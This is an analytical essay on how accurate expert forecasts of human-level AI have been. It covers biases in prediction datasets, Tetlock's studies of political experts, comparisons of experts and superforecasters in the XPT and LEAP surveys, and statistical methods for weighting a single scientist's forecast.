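The 18-year gap may exist because people who already expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career building it. AGI researchers may then have been optimists before they knew much about the subject. Or they may know something that other researchers don't. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the first explanation and concludes that AI researchers' predictions are probably too early, perhaps by decades, though expertise is hard to rule out. Opinion has since moved towards the AGI researchers' view. By early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was also about 2033, though for an easier definition of AGI. A correction of two decades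 therefore looks too large, at least for this group.

The oldest predictions were unusually optimistic. All six made before 1980 had waits shorter than the whole set's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so 1.6% of the time. This figure is valid only if the six predictions were independent, which is doubtful because the early researchers knew one another's opinions. When Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed "Simon and his colleagues" agreed.

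Predictions made after 1980 show little sign of a trend. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait it predicts is only 0.13. This is weaker support for a moving horizon than it seems, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show much about how opinion changes over several generations of researchers.

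### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that people hope to live to see the technology. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. It goes back to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. She listed people who had publicly predicted that minds would one day move into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. The two matched closely. But nobody kept her data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

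The MIRI dataset gives almost no support to the idea that people expect AI to arrive at about the time they will die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts used a simpler test. If the idea were right, a 30-year-old would predict a much longer wait than a 70-year-old, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation is −0.017, practically zero.

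Maes may still have been right about the predictions she studied, which were about moving a mind into a computer. Doing so would save the mind's owner from death, so it is easy to see how wishful thinking could affect the predicted date. Human-level AI would not save anyone from death so directly. The result is evidence that the hope of escaping death is not a major influence on AI dates. It doesn't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking, since a researcher who hopes for funding or fame could be too optimistic at any age.

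### Public statements and surveys

People who choose to make a public prediction may differ from colleagues who say nothing. The first sign of this came from the 1972 survey, in which 26 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, but Armstrong found no prediction published before the 1990s that gave a date more than 50 years ahead. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post he wrote on Sotala's behalf in 2013, concluded that mainstream researchers might be more pessimistic than those who publish predictions, but called the survey "a single datapoint".

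AI Impacts later compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. Two of the sets come from Alexander Kruel, a writer who asked a range of researchers roughly the same questions in 2011 and 2012.

| Survey and main participants | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Survey compared with statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
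| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 conference, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Future of Humanity Institute, AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| Klein, futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| AI@50, AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
| Bainbridge, others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

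AI Impacts puts this gap at roughly a decade, though elsewhere it writes "less than a decade" and, in a separate note, zero to two decades. All of these are reasonable readings of seven rough comparisons. The true gap could be larger, for two reasons. Kruel's interviews are in both the dataset and the list of surveys, so the comparison with his figures partly compares the same people with themselves. Also, the date in a public statement is often just one that the speaker happened to mention. Someone who says that AI will certainly exist by 2060 may think it more likely than not by 2040, but the dataset has 2060.

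Survey participants are a selected group too. AI Impacts notes that several early surveys took place at AGI conferences, which attract enthusiasts. Researchers have tried harder to avoid this in newer surveys. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues report that the 2023 survey, whose median date was 2047, had answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Most of the groups the organizers checked responded at similar rates.

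The gap between public predictions and survey answers persisted in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a repeated survey of AI experts. The great majority of their forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, but they have seen unreleased models, so we can't tell from the gap alone who is right. Surveys may represent the field's opinion better than public statements do, but that opinion can still be wrong.

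### Who speaks and who gets found

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon are more likely to be published. People tend to publish opinions they think will surprise others. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to write about its dangers than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print what that person writes.

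Early dates can dominate a collection of predictions even when nobody is trying to attract attention. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it in their books, and the other five will leave it out. The predictions collected from the books would have a median of about 2025, while the median for all ten writers is about 2050.

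A collector can add to the problem by recording only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's "yes" but left out Kapor's "no".

The strongest sceptics are missing from the data, because a person who thinks AI is impossible gives no date. Armstrong noticed that claims of impossibility were common in the early decades and that later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two". Some of the long waits in recent predictions may therefore come from people who would once have said "never" and been left off the graph. The search also seems to have missed some cautious predictions that included numbers. John McCarthy's 1977 range of five to 500 years is a wait of about 250 years under Armstrong's midpoint rule, yet Armstrong found no wait above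 50 years from that period.

The sample also depends on where the searchers looked. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in the cleaned set by origin:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close group of futurists who talked to one another, many of them on mailing lists, from the 1990s onwards.
- Twenty-three came from Kruel's interviews.
- The rest had other origins. Muehlhauser gives their number as 29, which would make 75 in total, so he probably meant 19.

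Almost two-thirds of the set therefore comes from one social circle and one interviewer. Both have ties to MIRI, which paid for the search. MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine-learning community would have found a fairly different set of predictions. Kruel's 23 interviewees were a varied group that included Timothy Gowers, Shane Legg and a historian, but they answered similar questions within about two years, so their answers are more like a small survey than 23 predictions volunteered separately.

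It matters whose predictions a collection includes, because experts disagree so much. In the 2025 expert panel, about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a large collection can therefore have a misleading median if it draws on an unrepresentative group.

### Accuracy before the event

Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions of its date that can be settled are those that have failed, so the failure rate among settled predictions is 100% even if the forecasters are excellent. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted in 2012 show that some people were too optimistic, but they give little evidence about the 80 predictions whose dates were still to come.

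The predictions made before 2000 come closest to a test of accuracy. In the cleaned set, the median predicted date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. The researchers were badly wrong, and the futurists may yet be right. But the comparison is unfair to the researchers, because most of them made their predictions much earlier than the futurists, when everyone had less evidence.

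Which group of researchers made the more accurate predictions since 2000 depends on when human-level AI arrives. The median prediction was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, so the AGI researchers' median will have been closer if it arrives before 2042, and the others' if it arrives later.

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year, and they may offer a clue to the accuracy of longer-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath. The link is loose, though, because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much a high score has to do with human-level AI. A forecaster who is right about FrontierMath may still be wrong by decades about the date of human-level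 AI.

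## Whether eminence predicts accuracy

Nobody seems to have checked whether winning a Turing Award goes with making better forecasts about AI. Researchers have instead compared experts with the public, and experts with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Those comparisons show whether knowing a subject helps people predict it, but they don't test eminence, because most experts are not eminent.

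A test of whether eminence predicts accuracy would compare leading scientists' predictions with those of ordinary scientists in the same field, on questions that events have since settled. Suppose Hinton forecasts AI better than a typical newspaper reader but no better than a competent, little-known researcher. Journalists would then be right to ask a researcher, but it wouldn't have to be Hinton.

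Surveys have recorded what some highly cited AI researchers expect, but most of those forecasts have not yet come due. The closest evidence on whether eminence predicts accuracy comes from political forecasting.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts, who took part anonymously, were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock wanted questions whose answers he could later look up, as he explained in Shrink Rap Radio's *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts* (2005). For example, if a government's debt stood at 35% of GDP, he asked whether it would stay within five points of that figure over the next ten years, rise above that range or fall below it.

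*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Dan Gardner and Tetlock, Cato Unbound, 2011) gives a total of about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The two figures probably describe the same data, because with three possible answers to each question, 28,000 predictions would contain 84,000 probabilities.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicts more of the same. Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On those questions, overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of the experts' knowledge, because their expected Brier score was 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

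Tetlock found that style of thinking mattered more than credentials. He called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions "foxes". *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review of his book on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives scores on a scale where the average expert gets zero and higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
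| Cautious extrapolation of each trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The best human forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models' predictions explained 47% on average. Among the experts, foxes predicted better inside their own fields than outside them, and hedgehogs did the opposite. Tetlock's explanation is that hedgehogs use their extra knowledge selectively, to justify more extreme predictions.

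### What Tetlock found about fame

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy. Among such background traits, fame had the strongest correlation with accuracy, with better-known experts being slightly less accurate.

Popular accounts made the finding sound much stronger. In a *New Yorker* review quoted in Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*, Louis Menand described accuracy as having "an inverse relationship" to an expert's self-confidence and renown. A mild correlation still leaves many famous experts who predict better than obscure ones, so it doesn't justify ignoring whichever expert is most famous.

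Fame probably doesn't cause the errors. Tetlock told Shrink Rap Radio that the hedgehogs in his study seemed somewhat more famous, and he has often argued that journalists prefer them. A guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who expects the government to survive. If hedgehogs predict worse and journalists call them more often, fame and error will be correlated even if becoming famous doesn't affect anyone's judgment. That correlation would be weak, though. If thinking like a hedgehog correlated at 0.3 with fame and −0.3 with accuracy, and fame had no other connection with accuracy, the correlation between fame and accuracy would be only −0.09.

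Journalists and readers select AI predictions in a similar way, so eminent scientists' famous predictions probably look worse than their full set of opinions would.

Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs are less accurate on average but would be overrepresented among the experts with the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions. This makes track records harder to interpret. His example was Winston Churchill, who saw early how dangerous Nazi Germany was but was badly wrong about self-government for India. Hinton was right to believe in neural networks during the decades when most of the field did not, but the same conviction may have led him to expect too much of them in radiology.

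Tetlock's result is only indirect evidence about scientists, because political commentators' fame depends heavily on the media, while a Turing Award depends on other researchers' opinion of a person's work. Gardner and Tetlock do write in Cato Unbound that a Nobel prize, a doctorate or a tenured post adds something "disconcertingly close to zero" to a person's ability to predict. But that is their judgment about political and economic forecasting, and their essay reports no separate result for prizewinners.

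They also suggest that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the point reached by an attentive reader of a good newspaper. This is less plausible for AI. An attentive reader of *The Economist* in early 2022 knew a good deal about elections and inflation but probably very little about how language models improve with size. Tetlock warned in 2005 that experts might do better in future studies. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, draws a milder lesson from Tetlock's book, that experts are bad at forecasting but other people are worse.

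### When intuition deserves trust

Experts have reliable intuition in some fields. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how judgment fails, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which they wrote together, concludes that an intuitive judgment deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn its regularities.

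Chess meets both conditions. Researchers estimated in 1973 that a master learns to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play, and players quickly find out whether a move was good. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care could also spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found that they were using real signs, some of them not yet in textbooks.

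Herbert Simon, one of the two researchers who made the chess estimate, defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. By that definition, he can't have had a trained intuition about the future of AI in 1957, because the field was only a few years old and nobody had yet seen a ten-year forecast about it succeed or fail.

AI researchers today are in a better position, but mainly for short forecasts. Someone who trains neural networks sees within days or weeks whether an idea worked, and can repeat this hundreds of times. In a thirty-year career, they can make and check only six five-year forecasts, one after another. The field's main methods may change two or three times in that period, so lessons from the first forecast may not apply to the last. A leading researcher's hunch that a training method will work therefore deserves much more trust than their hunch about AI in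 2040.

Confidence is no guide to accuracy either. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Technical standing doesn't protect people from trusting faulty intuition. In 1969 he and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for various studies. The experts followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew rules that would have given better answers.

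Kahneman and Klein also note that researchers usually identify experts by peer judgment. This works for fire captains, whose colleagues see how far each fire spreads. Scientists judge one another on discoveries and published papers, and rarely on whether their long-term predictions came true. Eminence could therefore be a poor measure of forecasting ability even if it is an excellent measure of scientific ability.

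### Psychologists and the pandemic

Scientists made many public predictions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers later checked the accuracy of similar ones. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) collected 719 statements that 213 psychologists made to the press in spring 2020. More than a quarter were outside the speaker's specialty, and few were based on research.

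Researchers asked an international group of 717 psychologists and 394 members of the American public whether loneliness, political polarization, violent crime and the like would rise or fall in the United States. The psychologists did no better than chance or the public when their predictions were compared with data from six months and a year later. Those who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate on it.

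Six months into the pandemic, a mostly new group of 270 psychologists estimated how the same things had already changed. Their answers were no better than chance either, so poor foresight can't fully explain the result, and this group also lacked knowledge of current conditions. AI researchers have an advantage here because anyone can test a current model or look up its scores.

The study is weaker evidence than a sample of 717 would suggest, because all the participants were predicting the same ten or fewer outcomes. If psychologists generally agreed with one another and answered about 70% of such questions correctly, they would still get five or fewer out of ten right about 15% of the time. The result is good evidence that psychologists were not excellent forecasters in 2020, but the study could have missed a modest skill.

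Even so, people in a further survey expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than most other scientists, politicians and ordinary people could.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The best test of expert forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

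Four of the results were about AI. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
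|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the olympiad question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both very poor. The difference is clearer in their log scores, which were −2.45 for the experts and −3.77 for the superforecasters.

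The last column is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

But the outcomes had a common cause. Developers built much better language models than most people expected, and the same models improved at mathematics, exam questions and reading. If this one development would produce all four results and nothing else would produce any of them, each group was in effect answering one question four times. On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, so the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1, which would raise an even chance only to 72%. If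 the four outcomes contained as much information as two independent ones, the ratio would be the square root of 65, or about 8 to 1.

The true figure is probably between 2.5 and 65, nearer the lower end. Olympiad gold required advances in reasoning that came after the language models of 2022 and 2023, so it was partly a separate event, but it was still much more likely given that MATH scores had already risen sharply.

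The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they expected more change in general. On climate technology, expecting more change made experts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These were different specialists, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But a group that consistently expects new technology to arrive quickly will seem better informed about AI even if it knows no more than other forecasters.

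### Parity, and the success of simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the experts in their own fields and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's third percentile.

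This large gap seems to contradict Gardner and Tetlock's view that more knowledge soon stops improving predictions. The difference may be partly because the tournament's questions were more technical than most of Tetlock's, and partly because its participants put in more effort. The tournament rewarded accuracy, and participants tried to persuade one another over several months.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Forecasting Research Institute staff point out that many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Assuming no change can't have worked well for AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The trend rule is harder to beat, and it also beat the average expert in Tetlock's study. A scientist's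 forecast about AI should therefore come with a reason to expect something other than the trend.

The rules may do better partly because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because a formula, unlike a person, weighs the same evidence the same way every time.

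Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament's groups. Combining forecasts therefore helped much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster, though even the median was no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with people's views about risks to humanity by 2100. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

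The groups can be compared again in 2030, when a question about AGI closes. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour, but otherwise it will be 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favour, which is hardly any evidence.

### What highly cited researchers expect

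None of the tournament's published results separates eminent AI researchers from the rest. An older survey comes closest. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported asking four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One group, TOP100, was the 100 living authors with the most citations in AI according to a Microsoft database. The other three groups were published researchers who belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, and attendees of conferences on AGI.

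| Group | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |

The TOP100 and the Greek researchers make the most useful comparison because both were technical AI researchers but differed greatly in standing. Their median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were the same. People who attended AGI conferences differed much more from either group, so interest in AGI seems to have affected expectations more than citations did. The TOP100 also gave machines a 50% chance of far surpassing people within 30 years of reaching that level, compared with 90% for the AGI group.

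These figures compare the groups' opinions and can't show which group was more accurate. Only the dates for a 10% chance have passed, and machines still can't do most professions, many of which involve physical work. Every group therefore gets the same Brier score, 0.01, on the part of its forecast that can be checked. The samples are also small, and the 29 highly cited authors who replied may not resemble the 71 who didn't.

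The survey's overall median of 2040 can also mislead. It matches the median of the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and is eight to ten years earlier than any other group's median. A journalist who cited it as the view of leading AI researchers would be giving a date ten years earlier than their median.

An earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, mixed more famous people with graduate students. The audience included every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field. Of 123 respondents, 41% said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The founders' generation had been far more optimistic at the start, but the published totals don't show how its surviving members voted.

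### Surveys of ordinary researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, covers people at every level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers from six leading conferences and journals had similar opinions. But in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. The two groups can't both be right, so at least one group's expectations reflect something other than evidence about AI.

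The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 17 years when they asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and an implied answer of 34 years when they named future years and asked for the probability of each. A difference between eminent and ordinary researchers would have to be very large to stand out from an effect of that size.

The survey's respondents expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the few tasks they put that far off, but it took three. The published result combines everyone's answers, so it doesn't show whether the leading researchers' predictions were more accurate.

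The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows comparisons among more professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes about AI in science, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's organizers compared each pair of expert professions on every question about the speed of progress in the first three surveys. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) found a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

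The organizers consider this close to what chance would produce. Chance alone would be expected to give about 20 significant results, so 32 leaves some room for real differences. Any such differences are probably small, and economists and employees of AI companies differed strikingly little. The public, however, predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. These are all comparisons of opinion rather than accuracy, and none compares leading members of a profession with ordinary ones.

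### LEAP's first outcomes

Some of LEAP's questions have begun to resolve. In Wave 2, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI met the stricter of those two conditions in 2026 by solving one. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable.

But the date it implied was much too late. If the chance of success was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 means about 27% by the end of 2030 and only 7% by the end of 2026. According to an unconfirmed figure, the experts' actual estimate for 2030 was 20%, which would score 0.64. The same people can therefore look well informed or badly wrong about the same event, depending on which deadline a grader picks.

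In a newer question, from April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest software tasks that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluation group METR. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

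On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast. If the figure doubled only once a year after that, it would reach about 4.9 hours by the end of December, and developers have since released much stronger models, so all three medians were almost certainly too low. The experts' and superforecasters' medians differed by six minutes, so we can't tell from this question which group understood AI better.

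In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts, so a rule of trusting whichever group expects faster progress would now favour the superforecasters instead.

### What the LEAP percentages mean

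LEAP's panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with the rapid scenario including AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The report at first gave LEAP's best-known result, 23%, as the experts' average probability of the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest to reality, so the 23% was a forecast of the panellists' choices rather than a probability of the scenario.

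The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. The organizers changed the wording of the report after the criticism. In 2030 a grader can compare the 23% with the actual vote, but can't give it a Brier score as a probability of rapid progress.

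LEAP's experts estimated the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. Their median answers were 80% and 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The 2050 date is conditional on agreement this century, so the year by which the experts see an even chance of agreement is later. It is roughly 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Superforecasters' median answers were 80% and 2047.

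Experts and superforecasters also agreed closely about how much AI will matter. On a scale of technological importance, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%. They gave 24% and 23% chances, respectively, that it will rank one step higher, with agriculture. Because these forecasts are so similar, even knowing the outcome would reveal little about which group forecasts better.

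### What a direct test would take

Past accuracy does predict future accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, forecasters' performance in one year correlated at 0.65 with their performance in the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. No study of credentials or fame has found a link nearly as strong.

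This correlation is hard to apply to an eminent scientist because it depends on having many forecasts from each person. If each yearly score in the tournament rested on 100 questions, the standard formula for shortening a test gives a correlation of only about 0.08 between scores on two sets of five questions. Most scientists have made about five public predictions that anyone can score, so their records provide very little information about how accurate their next prediction will be.

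Comparing groups is easier, since many people's forecasts can be pooled, but it still takes a lot of data. Suppose eminent scientists average a Brier score of 0.20 and ordinary researchers 0.25, and scores for single predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25. A study would need about 400 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer famous predictions than that since 1950, even before allowing for how they were selected and how many depend on the same few events.

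LEAP could use its existing panel to test whether eminence predicts accuracy, because highly cited computer scientists and less prominent ones already answer the same questions. The organizers would need to record each person's citations and prizes before the questions resolve, then compare scores among the computer scientists. The main obstacle is the number of separate outcomes, since a hundred forecasts of one benchmark are all scored against the same result.

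## How to weight one scientist's forecast

A journalist with a laureate's forecast about AI can usually find other evidence, such as a survey of experts or a trend line. The weight given to the forecast should depend on how much it adds to that evidence. The prize is no reason to add weight, because nobody has shown that prizewinners forecast better. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has tested experts' forecasts since the 1980s, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with "citations, status, or blue ribbons".

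Weighting a scientist's forecast takes four steps: correcting it for known bias, estimating the person's skill from their record, checking that the record covers the same kind of event, and combining the result with other forecasts. Much of this is easier in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2.

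### Bias and financial stakes

People who volunteer a date for human-level AI tend to name one about a decade earlier than people who answer surveys. A grader can correct for this by adding a few years to volunteered dates and leaving survey answers unchanged.

Financial stakes are harder to correct for, because nobody has measured their effect on AI forecasts. A reader can start by estimating how likely the person would be to make the same prediction if it were true and if it were false. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict rapid progress 90% of the time if it was coming and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The prediction then multiplies the odds of rapid progress by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For an independent researcher, the figures might be 60% and 20%, which would triple the odds. A reader who started at 30% would move to 39% after hearing the company head, or to 56% after hearing the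 researcher.

With the same figures, a statement against the speaker's interest is unusually informative. The odds fall by a factor of four (0.4/0.1) if the company head doesn't predict rapid progress, but only by a factor of two if the researcher doesn't.

Forecasters have a reason to be careful when they lose money by being wrong. Gary Marcus will lose money if he loses his bet with Miles Brundage, whereas an executive who is raising money gains from being believed today. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI among the inputs with predictive value, because investors lose money when they are wrong. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

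### What a short record can show

If three of a scientist's ten dated predictions came true, their observed hit rate is 30%. Luck can strongly affect a record of only ten predictions, so a better estimate of their true rate lies between 30% and the rate for similar people. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Suppose confident, dated predictions by prominent people come true 35% of the time, which is within the range that outside graders found for Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. If the grader treats this rate as worth 20 predictions, it counts as 7 hits in 20. Adding the scientist's own 3 hits in 10 gives 10 in 30, or 33%, which is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the scientist's next confident, dated prediction will come true.

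In general, the estimate is (km + h)/(k + n), where m is the group's hit rate, k is the number of observations that rate counts as, and h is how many of the person's n predictions came true. The person's own record gets a weight of n/(n + k). The table shows the result for someone whose predictions come true 60% of the time.

| Scored predictions | Weight on own record | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|
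| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 50% | 48% |
| 40 | 67% | 52% |
| 80 | 80% | 55% |

Most scientists have made about five public predictions, which is too few to change the estimate much. A scientist's own record counts as much as the group's only after 20 predictions that are independent of one another.

Counting the group rate as 20 observations assumes that scientists' true hit rates vary with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. This is a judgment, because nobody knows the real spread for AI scientists. If the spread is only 5 points, the group rate is worth about 90 observations, and a record of ten predictions is nearly useless. If the spread is 20 points, the group rate is worth about five observations, and ten predictions are quite informative.

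The group rate already reflects the group's bias towards early dates, so a grader who uses it shouldn't correct for that bias again. Hit rates depend on how bold the predictions were, so where rival forecasts exist, it is better to apply shrinkage to the difference between the person's Brier score and the rival's than to the person's hit rate.

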